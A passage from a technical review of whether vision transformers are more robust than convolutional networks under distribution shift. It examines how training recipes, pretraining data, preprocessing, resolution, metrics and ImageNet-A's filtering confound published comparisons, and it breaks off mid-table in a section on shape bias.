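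Their main measure is the relative corruption error. For one kind of shift, with *E*(*s*) as a network's error rate at strength *s*, it is

relative error = Σ [E(s) − E(0)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(0)]

The sums run over the strengths, and the final figure is the average over the shifts. It measures how much a network's mistakes increase as the shift grows, relative to the increase for AlexNet. The plain corruption error leaves out the subtraction, so it also counts the mistakes a network makes without any shift. Lower is better for both measures. All the networks in the table were trained only on ImageNet.

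| Network | Relative error | Plain error |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, older recipe | 0.926 | 0.569 |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT recipe | 0.746 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/16, DeiT III recipe | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 0.359 |

ConvNeXt-B does better on relative error than the ViT trained with either of the older recipes, but worse than the ViT trained with the DeiT III recipe. Someone who tested only one of these ViTs could therefore conclude that CNNs are more robust or that transformers are, depending on the recipe. ConvNeXt-B beats all three ViTs on plain error. Its accuracy on unshifted images is 93%, against 91% for the DeiT III version, and both fall to 79% under the strongest shifts.

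### Pretraining data

Pinto and colleagues also tested versions of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B that were not pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives accuracies in per cent, using the image preparation recommended for each network.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 85.5 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 48.6 |
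| ConvNeXt-B | none | 83.7 | 35.8 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 38.3 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21k | 84.8 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 45.4 |
| Swin-B | none | 83.1 | 34.4 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 32.6 |

Without pretraining, ConvNeXt-B scores 16.8 points lower on ImageNet-A and Swin-B scores 15.5 points lower. The two networks differ by only 2.8 points with pretraining and 1.4 without. Architecture matters more on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, where ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B by 3.2 points with pretraining and 5.7 without. The pretraining data still has a larger effect there, at 10 to 13 points.

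Pretraining makes little difference on ordinary photographs. Without it, both networks lose less than 2 points on ImageNet, and ConvNeXt-B loses no more on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. If only one of two networks were pretrained this way, the comparison would look almost fair on ImageNet but be off by 10 to 17 points on three of the four shifted sets. Pinto and colleagues say this happened in a 2021 study by Morrison and colleagues, which compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with CNNs trained only on ImageNet.

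More pretraining data doesn't always make up for an older training recipe. On *CNS-Bench*, pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered the relative error of a ViT-B/16 trained with an older recipe from 0.926 to 0.722, but a ViT-B/16 trained with the DeiT III recipe had a relative error of 0.610 without extra data.

### Preprocessing and input resolution

Before a network classifies a test image, software scales the image and cuts out its centre. In the standard procedure for ImageNet, it scales the image to 256×256 pixels and keeps the middle 224×224. The timm library, which distributes many of the checkpoints in this debate, recommends separate settings for each network. Pinto and colleagues used the standard procedure for their main results and repeated the tests with the recommended settings:

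| Network | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, recommended | ImageNet-A, standard | ImageNet-A, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 74.03 | 80.05 | 10.97 | 26.89 |
| BiT R152x4 | 78.16 | 84.49 | 30.84 | 58.52 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.38 | 84.33 | 47.08 | 46.36 |
| Swin-L | 85.83 | 85.95 | 59.52 | 58.96 |

The recommended settings hardly matter for ViT and Swin, but they more than double the accuracy of BiT R50x1 on ImageNet-A. (The paper's text gives the new accuracy as 38.98%, but its table lists that figure as the network's score on ImageNet-R.) ViT-L/16 beats BiT R152x4, a CNN, by 16 points on ImageNet-A with the standard procedure but loses by 12 with the recommended settings, even though both networks have the same weights in the two tests.

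The benefit isn't uniform. R50x1 does slightly worse with the recommended settings on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while R152x4 gains about 6 points on each.

These results may also explain why BiT R101x3 scored only 79% on ordinary images in Paul and Chen's tests. Pinto and colleagues got 78.2% for that network with the standard procedure and 84.2% with the recommended one. But preprocessing may not fully explain the network's low ImageNet-A score in Paul and Chen's tests, which was 10%, since it still reached 27% with the standard procedure.

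BiT's large gains probably come from input resolution, the number of pixels the network receives. Touvron and colleagues list BiT's ImageNet results for images 384 pixels wide (R101x3) and 480 pixels wide (R152x4), so a 224-pixel crop gives these networks far less detail than they are meant to receive.

Resolution also changes how large objects appear. Training usually crops a random part of each image and enlarges it to the input size, so objects look bigger than they do in test images. Testing at a higher resolution than in training enlarges the test objects and reduces this difference. A network can therefore do better at 224 pixels if most of its training uses smaller images. When Touvron and colleagues trained a ViT-B at 160 pixels and then briefly at 224, it scored 73.4% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 72.6% for one trained at 224 pixels throughout.

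ImageNet-A is especially sensitive to resolution. Pinto and colleagues tested versions of the networks fine-tuned on images 384 pixels wide. On ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-B rose from 52.6% to 63.3%, Swin-B from 49.9% to 62.2%, and ViT-L/16 from 46.4% to 63.1%, although none gained more than 1.5 points on ImageNet. Whichever of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B is tested at 384 pixels therefore beats the other at 224, ConvNeXt-B by 13 points and Swin-B by nearly 10.

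Some published comparisons contain mistakes of this kind. Rahman and Lee (2023), in *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model*, describe a "unified training setup" for 58 models, but they used released weights for most of them. Their table lists ConvNeXt at 87.8% on ImageNet and 35.79% on ImageNet-A. The ImageNet figure matches ConvNeXt-XL with pretraining and 384-pixel images, while the ImageNet-A figure exactly matches what Pinto and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt-B without pretraining. The row seems to combine results from two networks that differ in size, data and resolution.

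Going by this row, ConvNeXt loses 52 points between ImageNet and ImageNet-A. Pinto and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-XL at 384 pixels loses only 18. Rahman and Lee suggest that self-attention is a key to doing well on ImageNet-A, but their table is poor evidence for that because they misreported their strongest CNN.

### Parameters, computation and accuracy

Researchers can match two networks by number of parameters, by computation or by accuracy on ordinary images. Matching one of these usually leaves the others unequal. The next table shows networks from a comparison by Touvron and colleagues, all trained only on ImageNet. ViT-S and ViT-B use the DeiT III training recipe, and the ResNets use the 600-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues. Computation is in billions of arithmetic operations per image, and speed is in images per second on one graphics processor.

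| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation | Speed | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 2,587 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| ViT-S | 22.0 | 4.6 | 1,891 | 81.4 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 7.9 | 1,586 | 81.5 | 70.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.5 | 8.5 | 874 | 83.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 17.5 | 831 | 83.8 | 73.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 15.4 | 563 | 83.8 | 73.4 |

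ViT-S can score higher than, about the same as, or lower than a CNN on ImageNet-V2, depending on which properties are matched. It scores 1.8 points higher than ResNet-50, which is similar in parameters and computation. The difference is 0.2 points between ViT-S and ResNet-101, which has the same ImageNet accuracy to within 0.1 points but twice as many parameters. ViT-S scores 3.5 points lower than EfficientNetV2-S, which has the same number of parameters but does nearly twice as much computation, partly because it takes larger images as input.

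ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B have similar parameter counts and ImageNet accuracy, and their accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is nearly equal. But ConvNeXt-B runs about a third slower on the hardware tested, even though it does 12% less computation. Touvron and colleagues warn that the models they compare may not all have been tuned with equal effort.

Parameters and computation come apart because a network uses most of its weights many times per image. A ViT applies nearly all of its weights once to every patch, so

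operations ≈ parameters × patches

For ViT-B/16, that gives 86.6 million × 196 ≈ 17 billion operations, close to the 17.5 billion in the table. Most of the difference comes from comparing patches with each other. With 32-pixel patches an image has only 49 patches, so ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations and ViT-L/16 about 60 billion, although both have roughly 305 million parameters. Pinto and colleagues use this pair to argue against matching models by parameters. When models are matched by computation, ViT-L/32 should be compared with ViT-B/16, which has far fewer parameters but is more accurate and more robust.

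Pinto and colleagues also looked for a better measure of network capacity that could predict how well different kinds of network generalize. They tried the path norm, which is calculated by squaring all the weights, giving the network an image in which every value is 1, and adding up the outputs. The path norm was between 72 and 298 for the BiT models and below 1 for ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, with no consistent relation to accuracy. For Swin-B it was 0.04 with pretraining and −315 without. A second measure, based on the size of the weight matrices, also failed to predict generalization. The researchers concluded that these measures are no more useful than counting parameters.

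Matching models by accuracy avoids having to match their capacity, but researchers may then have to choose between models that differ in size and models that differ in training. Bai and colleagues, for instance, paired a fully trained DeiT-S with the larger ResNet-101, and a briefly trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50.

### One recipe for both or the best recipe for each

Wightman and colleagues provide a simple way to describe the dispute between those who give both architectures one recipe, as Bai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mostly did, and Pinto and colleagues, who give each its own:

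accuracy = f(A, T, N)

Researchers can compare vision transformers and convolutional networks by training both with the same recipe. But if that recipe suits one architecture better, the result depends on which recipe they happened to choose.

To see how serious this is, Wightman and colleagues put significant effort into finding the best recipe for ResNet-50 and, separately, for DeiT-S. Both recipes used 300 epochs and the same batch size. They then trained each network with both recipes:

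| Network | ImageNet, ResNet's recipe | ImageNet, DeiT's recipe | ImageNet-V2, ResNet's recipe | ImageNet-V2, DeiT's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 69.2 |

The winner on ImageNet depends on which training recipe the two models share. ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S by 0.3 points when both use ResNet-50's recipe, and DeiT-S wins by 1.2 points when both use DeiT-S's. Switching recipes changes the gap by 1.5 points, while the average difference between the architectures across the two recipes is less than 0.5 points.

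Results on ImageNet-V2 are more consistent, with DeiT-S ahead under both recipes. However, its lead with ResNet's recipe is only 0.2 points, which could easily be luck. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.23 points on ImageNet-V2, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about √2 × 0.23 ≈ 0.33 points.

When each network is trained with its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2, and the ImageNet-V2 lead is too large to be due to chance alone. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, each extra point on ImageNet comes with about 1.5 more on ImageNet-V2, so higher standard accuracy would explain about 0.7 of the 1.3 points. The remaining 0.6 is less than two standard deviations, which makes it weak evidence for an advantage of the transformer itself.

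The length of a shared training recipe can also determine which model scores higher. With the 100-epoch recipe of Wightman and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 78.1% on ImageNet and ViT-S only 73.8%. With their 600-epoch recipe, the scores were 80.4% and 80.6%. The two recipes also differ in image size and regularization, but the result supports the complaint that 100 epochs are too few for a transformer.

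This problem also affects comparisons between transformers. Touvron and colleagues trained Swin-B with their ViT recipe, without searching for settings that suit Swin, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.5% with its original recipe to 82.2%. The same change raised ViT-B from 81.8% to 83.1%, putting it ahead of Swin-B.

A shared recipe is still useful when the networks are similar, as when Wang and colleagues changed one part of a CNN at a time. It can also give strong evidence across architectures if the network with the less suitable training wins. The Robust-ResNets trained with DeiT's recipe beat DeiT-S on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and DeiT-S with a third of its usual training beat every ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. In both cases, a fairer recipe would probably have widened the lead. But if the winner had the more suitable recipe, as in Bai and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, we can't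 tell how much of the lead comes from the architecture.

A network's best recipe is only the best that anyone has found and released. ResNet-50 was six years old when Wightman and colleagues added more than 4 points to the standard version's accuracy with a better recipe. The weak ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues tested is another example. A comparison of released models therefore partly measures how much work people have put into each one.

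An equal tuning budget would remove some of this bias. Researchers would spend the same budget trying training recipes for each architecture, choose the best recipe using ordinary validation images, and only then test on shifted images, with several random seeds. They would have to choose whether to measure the budget in trials or computing time, because one network may take much longer to train. They would also need a range of recipes that doesn't favour either architecture, because AdamW made ResNet-50 worse in Bai and colleagues' experiments, while some transformers fail to train with SGD.

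The experiment by Wightman and colleagues comes closest to equal tuning, though they did not count their trials for each network. The only natural shift they tested was ImageNet-V2, on which different architectures perform similarly. A comparison with equal tuning on ImageNet-A would be more informative, because the strongest results for transformers come from that test set.

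## How the choice of measure and test set changes the answer

Even when two networks have each had suitable training, their ranking can depend on the measure researchers use. In Pinto and colleagues' comparison with standard preprocessing, however, the CNN ConvNeXt-XL was more robust than the transformer Swin-L on both measures. It had higher accuracy on ImageNet-A (61.1%, against 59.5%) and lost slightly fewer points between ImageNet and ImageNet-A (25.5, against 26.3).

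ConvNeXt-XL beats Swin-L by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, but it is also 0.75 points more accurate on ImageNet. Within these two families, each extra point on ImageNet comes with 8 to 9 more points on ImageNet-A, so ConvNeXt-XL should lead by about 6 points. Swin-L is therefore 4 to 5 points ahead in effective robustness, which adjusts for ImageNet accuracy. Someone choosing a checkpoint would still take ConvNeXt-XL, even though the same results could be cited as evidence for attention.

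Effective robustness can mislead when two networks differ a lot in standard accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that a network moves above the accuracy trend if it guesses at random on some images. On the invented trend used earlier, a network with 80% accuracy on ordinary images scores 66.5% under shift. If it guesses on half of the images, its accuracy falls to about 40% on ordinary images and 33% under shift. The trend predicts only 25% under shift for a network with 40% accuracy, so guessing raises its effective robustness from 0 to about 8 points.

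### What the large testbeds found about architecture

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their 78 standard models ranged from early CNNs such as AlexNet to newer ones such as EfficientNet. On ImageNet-V2, newer designs scored higher by almost exactly the amount their ImageNet accuracy predicted. None of the models was a ViT, so we can't tell from these results whether attention is an exception.

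Miller and colleagues included methods that differ from a ResNet much more than a transformer does. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, one line explained 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models. The models included random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare raw pixels and learn no features. If such methods lie on the same line as CNNs, replacing convolution with attention seems unlikely to move a network far from it.

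Miller and colleagues state that the trends hold for vision transformers, and they suggest that changes of architecture may not affect the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. But their direct evidence about transformers is thin, because their lists of models include only one vision transformer, a CLIP network. It and the other CLIP network, a ResNet-50, both have around 60% accuracy on ImageNet and lie above the trend on all the natural test sets. Since this is true of both the transformer and the CNN, the likely cause is something they share, such as their training on 400 million captioned images.

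### Why architecture might not matter

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of how such trends could arise. The model has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each image is a point in *d* dimensions. Points of class *y* scatter around the centre *y*μ with noise σ in every direction. The shift moves the centres to *y*(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ.

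A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Substituting the shifted centres and noise gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ

Without the last term, this is a straight line whose slope depends only on the shift. The last term depends on θ·Δ, which measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. For a random direction, θ·Δ is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.003 in the 100,000 dimensions the researchers simulated, so every classifier lands almost exactly on the line.

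This works only if the shift is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues describe two exceptions. In the first, the pretraining data contains information about the shift, which can lift a network above the line. Large-scale pretraining resembles this case. In the second, an adversary who knows the networks chooses a shift that hurts them, and there may be no line. The filtering of ImageNet-A resembles this case. The model covers only linear classifiers, so it shows how architecture could be irrelevant but doesn't prove that it is.

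### A trend that depends on the training data

When models are pretrained on different data, their effective robustness can depend on the test set used for baseline accuracy, even before architectures are compared. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images. They plotted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 against accuracy on ImageNet, and the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models. When they replaced ImageNet on the horizontal axis with held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

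A network tends to do worse on test images that don't match its training data. If researchers use those images as the in-distribution test, the trend predicts too low a score for the network under shift, and the network gets credit for robustness when it beats that prediction. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two test sets, one for each kind of training data. With *x* and *y* as the two accuracies, the prediction *b* is

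logit(b(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + c

so the models lie near a plane instead of a line. For CLIP models trained on LAION images, average effective robustness was 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only in-distribution test, and zero with both tests. On ImageNet-R, the plane explained 98% of the variance across 107 models, while the line explained only 22%.

Shi and colleagues fitted these planes mostly to networks with ResNet designs, then checked them on models from other groups. One set was ViT-based CLIP models trained on YFCC images. Their effective robustness averaged +5.4 points with ImageNet as the only in-distribution test. With both in-distribution tests, the average was −1.3 points, and the figure for ImageNet-Sketch was −4.2. The transformers' apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the training data, although the training details also differed.

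Results for ResNets and ViTs are not reported separately among the 36 models trained only on ImageNet. The standard deviation of effective robustness across these models is 0.5 points on ImageNet-V2, so any difference between the architectures there is probably small. On ObjectNet the standard deviation is 4.1 points, so the difference could be much larger.

If two networks have the same pretraining, the bias from a mismatched in-distribution test should affect them about equally. The correction requires knowing what the training data contain, so outside researchers can't apply it to networks trained on Google's internal JFT-300M dataset.

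*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) uses another measure, the share of a network's ImageNet accuracy that remains under natural shift. The paper counts a network as robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Of more than 200 models, only BASIC, ALIGN and the larger CLIP qualified. All three learned from images paired with text. ALIGN's image network is an EfficientNet, which is a CNN, and the paper lists the other two as ViTs.

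Four networks in that analysis have ImageNet accuracies between 85.2% and 86.4%. A ViT-L/16 keeps 66% of its accuracy, SEER (a CNN trained without labels) keeps 68%, a ResNeXt trained on a billion images keeps 79%, and BASIC keeps 97%. BASIC and the ViT-L/16, the most and least robust of the four, are both labeled ViTs in the paper. These percentages are averages that may not cover exactly the same test sets, because the makers of some private models published only partial results, but the 31-point gap is too large for that alone to explain.

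The 90% threshold also separates two models with nearly the same accuracy on the shifted images. The larger CLIP passes because it keeps 94% of its 75.5% ImageNet accuracy, while EfficientNet-L2, a CNN, fails because it keeps 81% of its 88.3%. Both work out to an average of about 71% on the shifted images.

### Pairs with equal accuracy

These disagreements between measures disappear when two networks have the same in-distribution accuracy. Take networks *f* and *g* that both score *x* on ImageNet. Their difference in effective robustness is

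ρ(f) − ρ(g) = [shifted accuracy of f − b(x)] − [shifted accuracy of g − b(x)]

= shifted accuracy of f − shifted accuracy of g

When two networks tie on ImageNet, the trend cancels out of the comparison, so researchers don't need to fit it or agree on which models should define it. The network with the higher accuracy on the shifted images also loses fewer points and keeps a larger share of its accuracy. If the two were trained on different data, however, the problem that Shi and colleagues found remains, because they may not tie on other ordinary images.

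Real pairs rarely match exactly. For a small mismatch, the slope of the trend gives the correction:

slope = m · b(1 − b) / (x(1 − x))

If *m* = 1 and accuracy is 86% on ImageNet and 76% on ImageNet-V2, the slope is about 1.5, so a 0.3-point mismatch on ImageNet explains about half a point of the difference on ImageNet-V2. It explains about 2.5 points on ImageNet-A at the rates seen among ConvNeXts and Swins.

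The table shows five pairs from Pinto and colleagues, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Each number is the transformer's accuracy minus the CNN's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the CNN is ahead. "384" means both networks were fine-tuned on images 384 pixels wide.

| CNN | Transformer | Preprocessing | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
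| ConvNeXt-B | Swin-L | standard | +0.3 | +6.9 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| BiT R152x2 | ViT-B/16 | standard | 0.0 | −3.0 | −4.9 | −0.5 | −17.5 |
| BiT R152x2 | ViT-L/16 | recommended | +0.2 | −6.6 | +10.7 | +0.7 | +9.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 384 | Swin-B, 384 | recommended | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 384 | Swin-L, 384 | recommended | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

Swin-L beats ConvNeXt-B by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A, and its 0.3-point lead on ImageNet explains only about a third of that. On ImageNet-Sketch, the two score almost the same. But Swin-L has 195 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B has 88 million, so we can't tell from this pair how much of the difference is due to attention and how much to size.

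BiT R152x2, a CNN, and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same measured accuracy on ImageNet, 78.00% and 78.01%, but BiT is more accurate on all four shifted sets, by 17.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The two models match on ImageNet only because the standard preprocessing lowers BiT's accuracy. With its recommended settings, BiT scores 84.17%, more than 6 points above the weak ViT-B/16 checkpoint.

BiT R152x2, at 84.17%, instead matches ViT-L/16, which has 304 million parameters to BiT's 232 million. The CNN is now ahead by 6.6 points on ImageNet-A, while the transformer is ahead by 10.7 on ImageNet-R and 9.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. A researcher who tested only on ImageNet-A would conclude that the CNN is much more robust, which is true for those images, but the opposite is true for the drawings and artworks in the other two sets.

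The two pairs at 384 pixels give the best comparisons in the table, because the networks in each pair match in size, pretraining data and resolution as well as accuracy. Their scores differ by less than 2 points on every test set. ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B on all four sets, but the larger networks lead on two each. If attention made a large difference to robustness, these gaps should be larger.

Even these matches are approximate on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, because Pinto and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy over all 1,000 classes rather than the 200 in each set.

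On ImageNet-V2, the largest gap in the table is 1.2 points, and the mismatch in ImageNet accuracy explains about 0.5 points of it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that networks trained only on ImageNet stay within 1 point of the ImageNet-V2 trend, and these pretrained pairs behave much the same way. Choosing between a CNN and a transformer of equal accuracy makes little difference for new photographs collected the way ImageNet's were.

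### Why ImageNet-A is a poor referee

Much of the evidence that transformers are more robust, including Bai and colleagues' result for equally accurate networks, comes from ImageNet-A. That test set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a network's score depends both on how good it is and on how closely its mistakes resemble the ResNet-50's.

An example with invented figures shows how much the resemblance could matter. Suppose the ResNet-50 and two other networks each classify 80% of the unfiltered pool of photographs correctly. One of the two is a close relative of the ResNet-50 and repeats 75% of its mistakes, while the other has a different design and repeats 60%. After the filtering leaves only the photographs that the ResNet-50 got wrong, the relative scores 25% and the other network scores 40%, although they were equally accurate on the whole pool. Any difference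 in shared mistakes would have the same kind of effect.

Taori and colleagues saw the effect of ImageNet-A's filtering in their testbed. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance level for 200 classes. Above that accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The trend bends so sharply at the ResNet-50 that they had to fit it in two pieces. Shi and colleagues excluded ImageNet-A from their study because of the filtering.

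The same thing has happened with language models on Swag, a test of commonsense inference whose questions were also filtered using existing models. At its release, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for particular kinds of model.

Pinto and colleagues call comparisons between ResNets and other architectures on ImageNet-A unfair for this reason. The comparison by Bai and colleagues is especially vulnerable to this problem because their CNN, a ResNet-50, has the same design as the model used to filter the images. Its weights were different, but it presumably repeated many of that model's mistakes. Nobody has measured how much of the transformer's 9-point lead comes from the filtering.

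The filter can't explain every result on ImageNet-A. BiT is also a ResNet, so the filter puts it at a disadvantage, but it still beats the equally accurate ViT-L/16 by 6.6 points. A likely reason is that BiT's recommended settings appear to use larger input images. A gap on ImageNet-A can therefore come from the filter, the image resolution or a real difference in robustness, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

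ImageNet-A is more useful for comparing networks that are about equally different from the ResNet-50 used to filter its images, such as two transformers. It is less clearly suited to comparing ConvNeXt with Swin, because ConvNeXt began as a modified ResNet-50. A fairer test would also filter the same pool of images with a transformer and report scores on both sets.

### Sampling error and single training runs

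Small gaps raise the further question of whether they would survive a new sample of images. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images. If a network gets a share *p* of *n* images right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.57 points for a network that scores 60%. The difference between two such networks, each tested on its own sample, has a standard error of √2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.8 points. ConvNeXt-XL's lead of 1.6 points over Swin-L is twice that, which is borderline.

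Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let *u* be the share of images that only ConvNeXt-XL gets right and *v* the share that only Swin-L gets right. The standard error of the difference is then

√((u + v − (u − v)²)/n)

If exactly one of the two networks is right on 20% of the images, the standard error of the lead is 0.5 points, and the lead is about three times that. Pinto and colleagues report only total scores, so the true percentage is unknown, but the lead is probably not just due to chance in which images were chosen.

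On ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 images, the corresponding error for separate samples is about 0.6 points. Four of the five gaps in the table of pairs are around that size or smaller, and we can't rule out chance as the explanation for those four without knowing how often the networks disagree.

These formulas treat every image as independent. To test the effect of dependence, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of varying numbers of originals. A linear fit explained 94% of the variance between models when there were hundreds of originals per class, but only 66% when there were very few. A large test set with many similar images is therefore less informative than one of the same size with independent images.

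Scores also vary by chance between training runs. Pinto and colleagues tested one released checkpoint of each network, and each point in the main plots of Miller and colleagues is a single trained model. If retraining typically moves a score on ImageNet-A by half a point, as seems plausible from ConvNeXt's variation on ImageNet, the difference between two single runs varies by about 0.7 points. Combining this with the 0.5 points from the choice of images gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, which puts ConvNeXt-XL's lead below two standard errors.

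Averaging over several runs helps only in some cases. On the tumour slides mentioned earlier, Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, but the line explained only 39% of the variance, compared with 40% for single runs. After they added colour changes to the training images to imitate differences between hospitals, averaging raised the figure from 77% to 95%.

For ImageNet-A, the number of runs needed to compare two architectures depends on the size of the gap between them. If single runs have a standard deviation of half a point, a half-point gap reaches two standard errors only with eight runs of each architecture, even before counting the sampling error from the test images.

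## Whether attention makes a network rely on different features

The usual explanation for a transformer's robustness is that it relies more on an object's shape, which survives many shifts. Texture and background can predict the class well in the training images but fail elsewhere. For example, a cow's coat and the grass around it can help identify the cow in a photograph, but a pencil sketch lacks the coat's texture and a photograph taken on a beach lacks the grass. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so it should pick up texture easily. Self-attention can compare distant patches from the first layer, which should make the overall shape easier to use.

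This explanation holds only if transformers rely on different features from CNNs and that difference makes them more accurate under natural shift. Most of the experiments test only whether the features differ.

### Shape and texture

The standard test uses cue-conflict images, made by style transfer, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is

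shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. If a network assigns 30 of 100 images to the shape's class, 30 to the texture's class and 40 to other classes, its shape bias is 50%.

Naseer and colleagues found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S than in ResNet-50, but the two differed in augmentation as well as architecture.

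Vishniakov and colleagues made a better comparison with their pairs of ViTs and ConvNeXts. The table gives shape bias in per cent.

| Training | Network | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ConvNeXt | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Supervised | ViT | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| CLIP | ConvNeXt | – | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| CLIP | ViT | – | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |

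With supervised training, the ViT has a higher shape bias than ConvNeXt at every size, and its lead grows from 3 points to 16. With CLIP training, the ViT leads by only half a point at the base size, and ConvNeXt leads by 3 points at the next size and 8.5 at the largest.

Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt may learn more texture because convolution is local. Locality can't put a fixed limit on shape bias, though, since the largest CLIP ConvNeXt has a higher shape bias than any ViT in the table. Part of the supervised gap could also come from the ViTs' DeiT III recipe, because its grey and blurred training images may reduce a network's reliance on texture.

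Training can change shape bias far more than architecture does. When Naseer and colleagues trained a DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet, where local texture doesn't indicate the class, its shape bias reached 93%, about the human level. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was only 52.5%.

As a compromise, they also trained a DeiT-S on ordinary labels and a shape-biased teacher at the same time, with an extra vector, the shape token, to learn from the teacher. Predictions from the usual class token had a shape bias of 39% and an ImageNet accuracy of 75.3%, while those from the shape token had a shape bias of 47% and an accuracy of 67.7%. The weight a transformer gives to shape can therefore depend on which of its outputs is used. The teacher was a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, so the transformer learned about shape from a CNN.

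### Occlusion and shuffled patches

Naseer and colleagues also cite their occlusion test, in which DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy with half of the image blacked out and ResNet-50 kept almost none. On such images, the early layers of a DeiT-B attend to all areas, while the deeper layers concentrate on the squares that are still visible. The network's final features also change slowly as more squares are blacked out. The table gives the correlation between these features and those of the full image.

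| Network | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

This is good evidence that a transformer can ignore blank patches, but it doesn't show that the transformer uses shape. Naseer and colleagues point out that a network that relied only on texture might also cope well when part of an object was missing, because any visible piece of fur still looks like fur, so they turned to the shape-bias tests. Removing mainly the object or mainly the background doesn't show whether the transformers use shape either, because they did better than the CNN in both cases.

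The shuffling test is some evidence against the idea that transformers depend on shape. Rearranging an image's patches destroys the object's outline but keeps the texture inside each patch. A network that needed the overall shape should do badly on these images, but the DeiTs did better than the CNNs. This suggests that a DeiT can recognise many objects from local pieces, which is a different advantage from relying on shape.

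### A digit beside a photograph

Pinto and colleagues tested whether attention leads a network to use all the information available to it. They joined a handwritten digit from MNIST, a simple dataset, to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training images, each digit always appeared with the same kind of object. For example, a 0 might appear with a car and a 1 with a truck. The network had to tell the two combinations apart, and it could get every answer right from either half of the image alone.

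After the networks were fine-tuned for three epochs, either the digit or the photograph in each test image was replaced with a random one. If a network relies on the digit, its accuracy should fall to about 50% when the digit is random and stay the same when the photograph is random. The table also includes two further tests, on backgrounds and on cue-conflict images. All figures are accuracies in per cent except the background gap, which is in percentage points.

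| Network | Random digit | Random photograph | Background gap | Cue-conflict accuracy |
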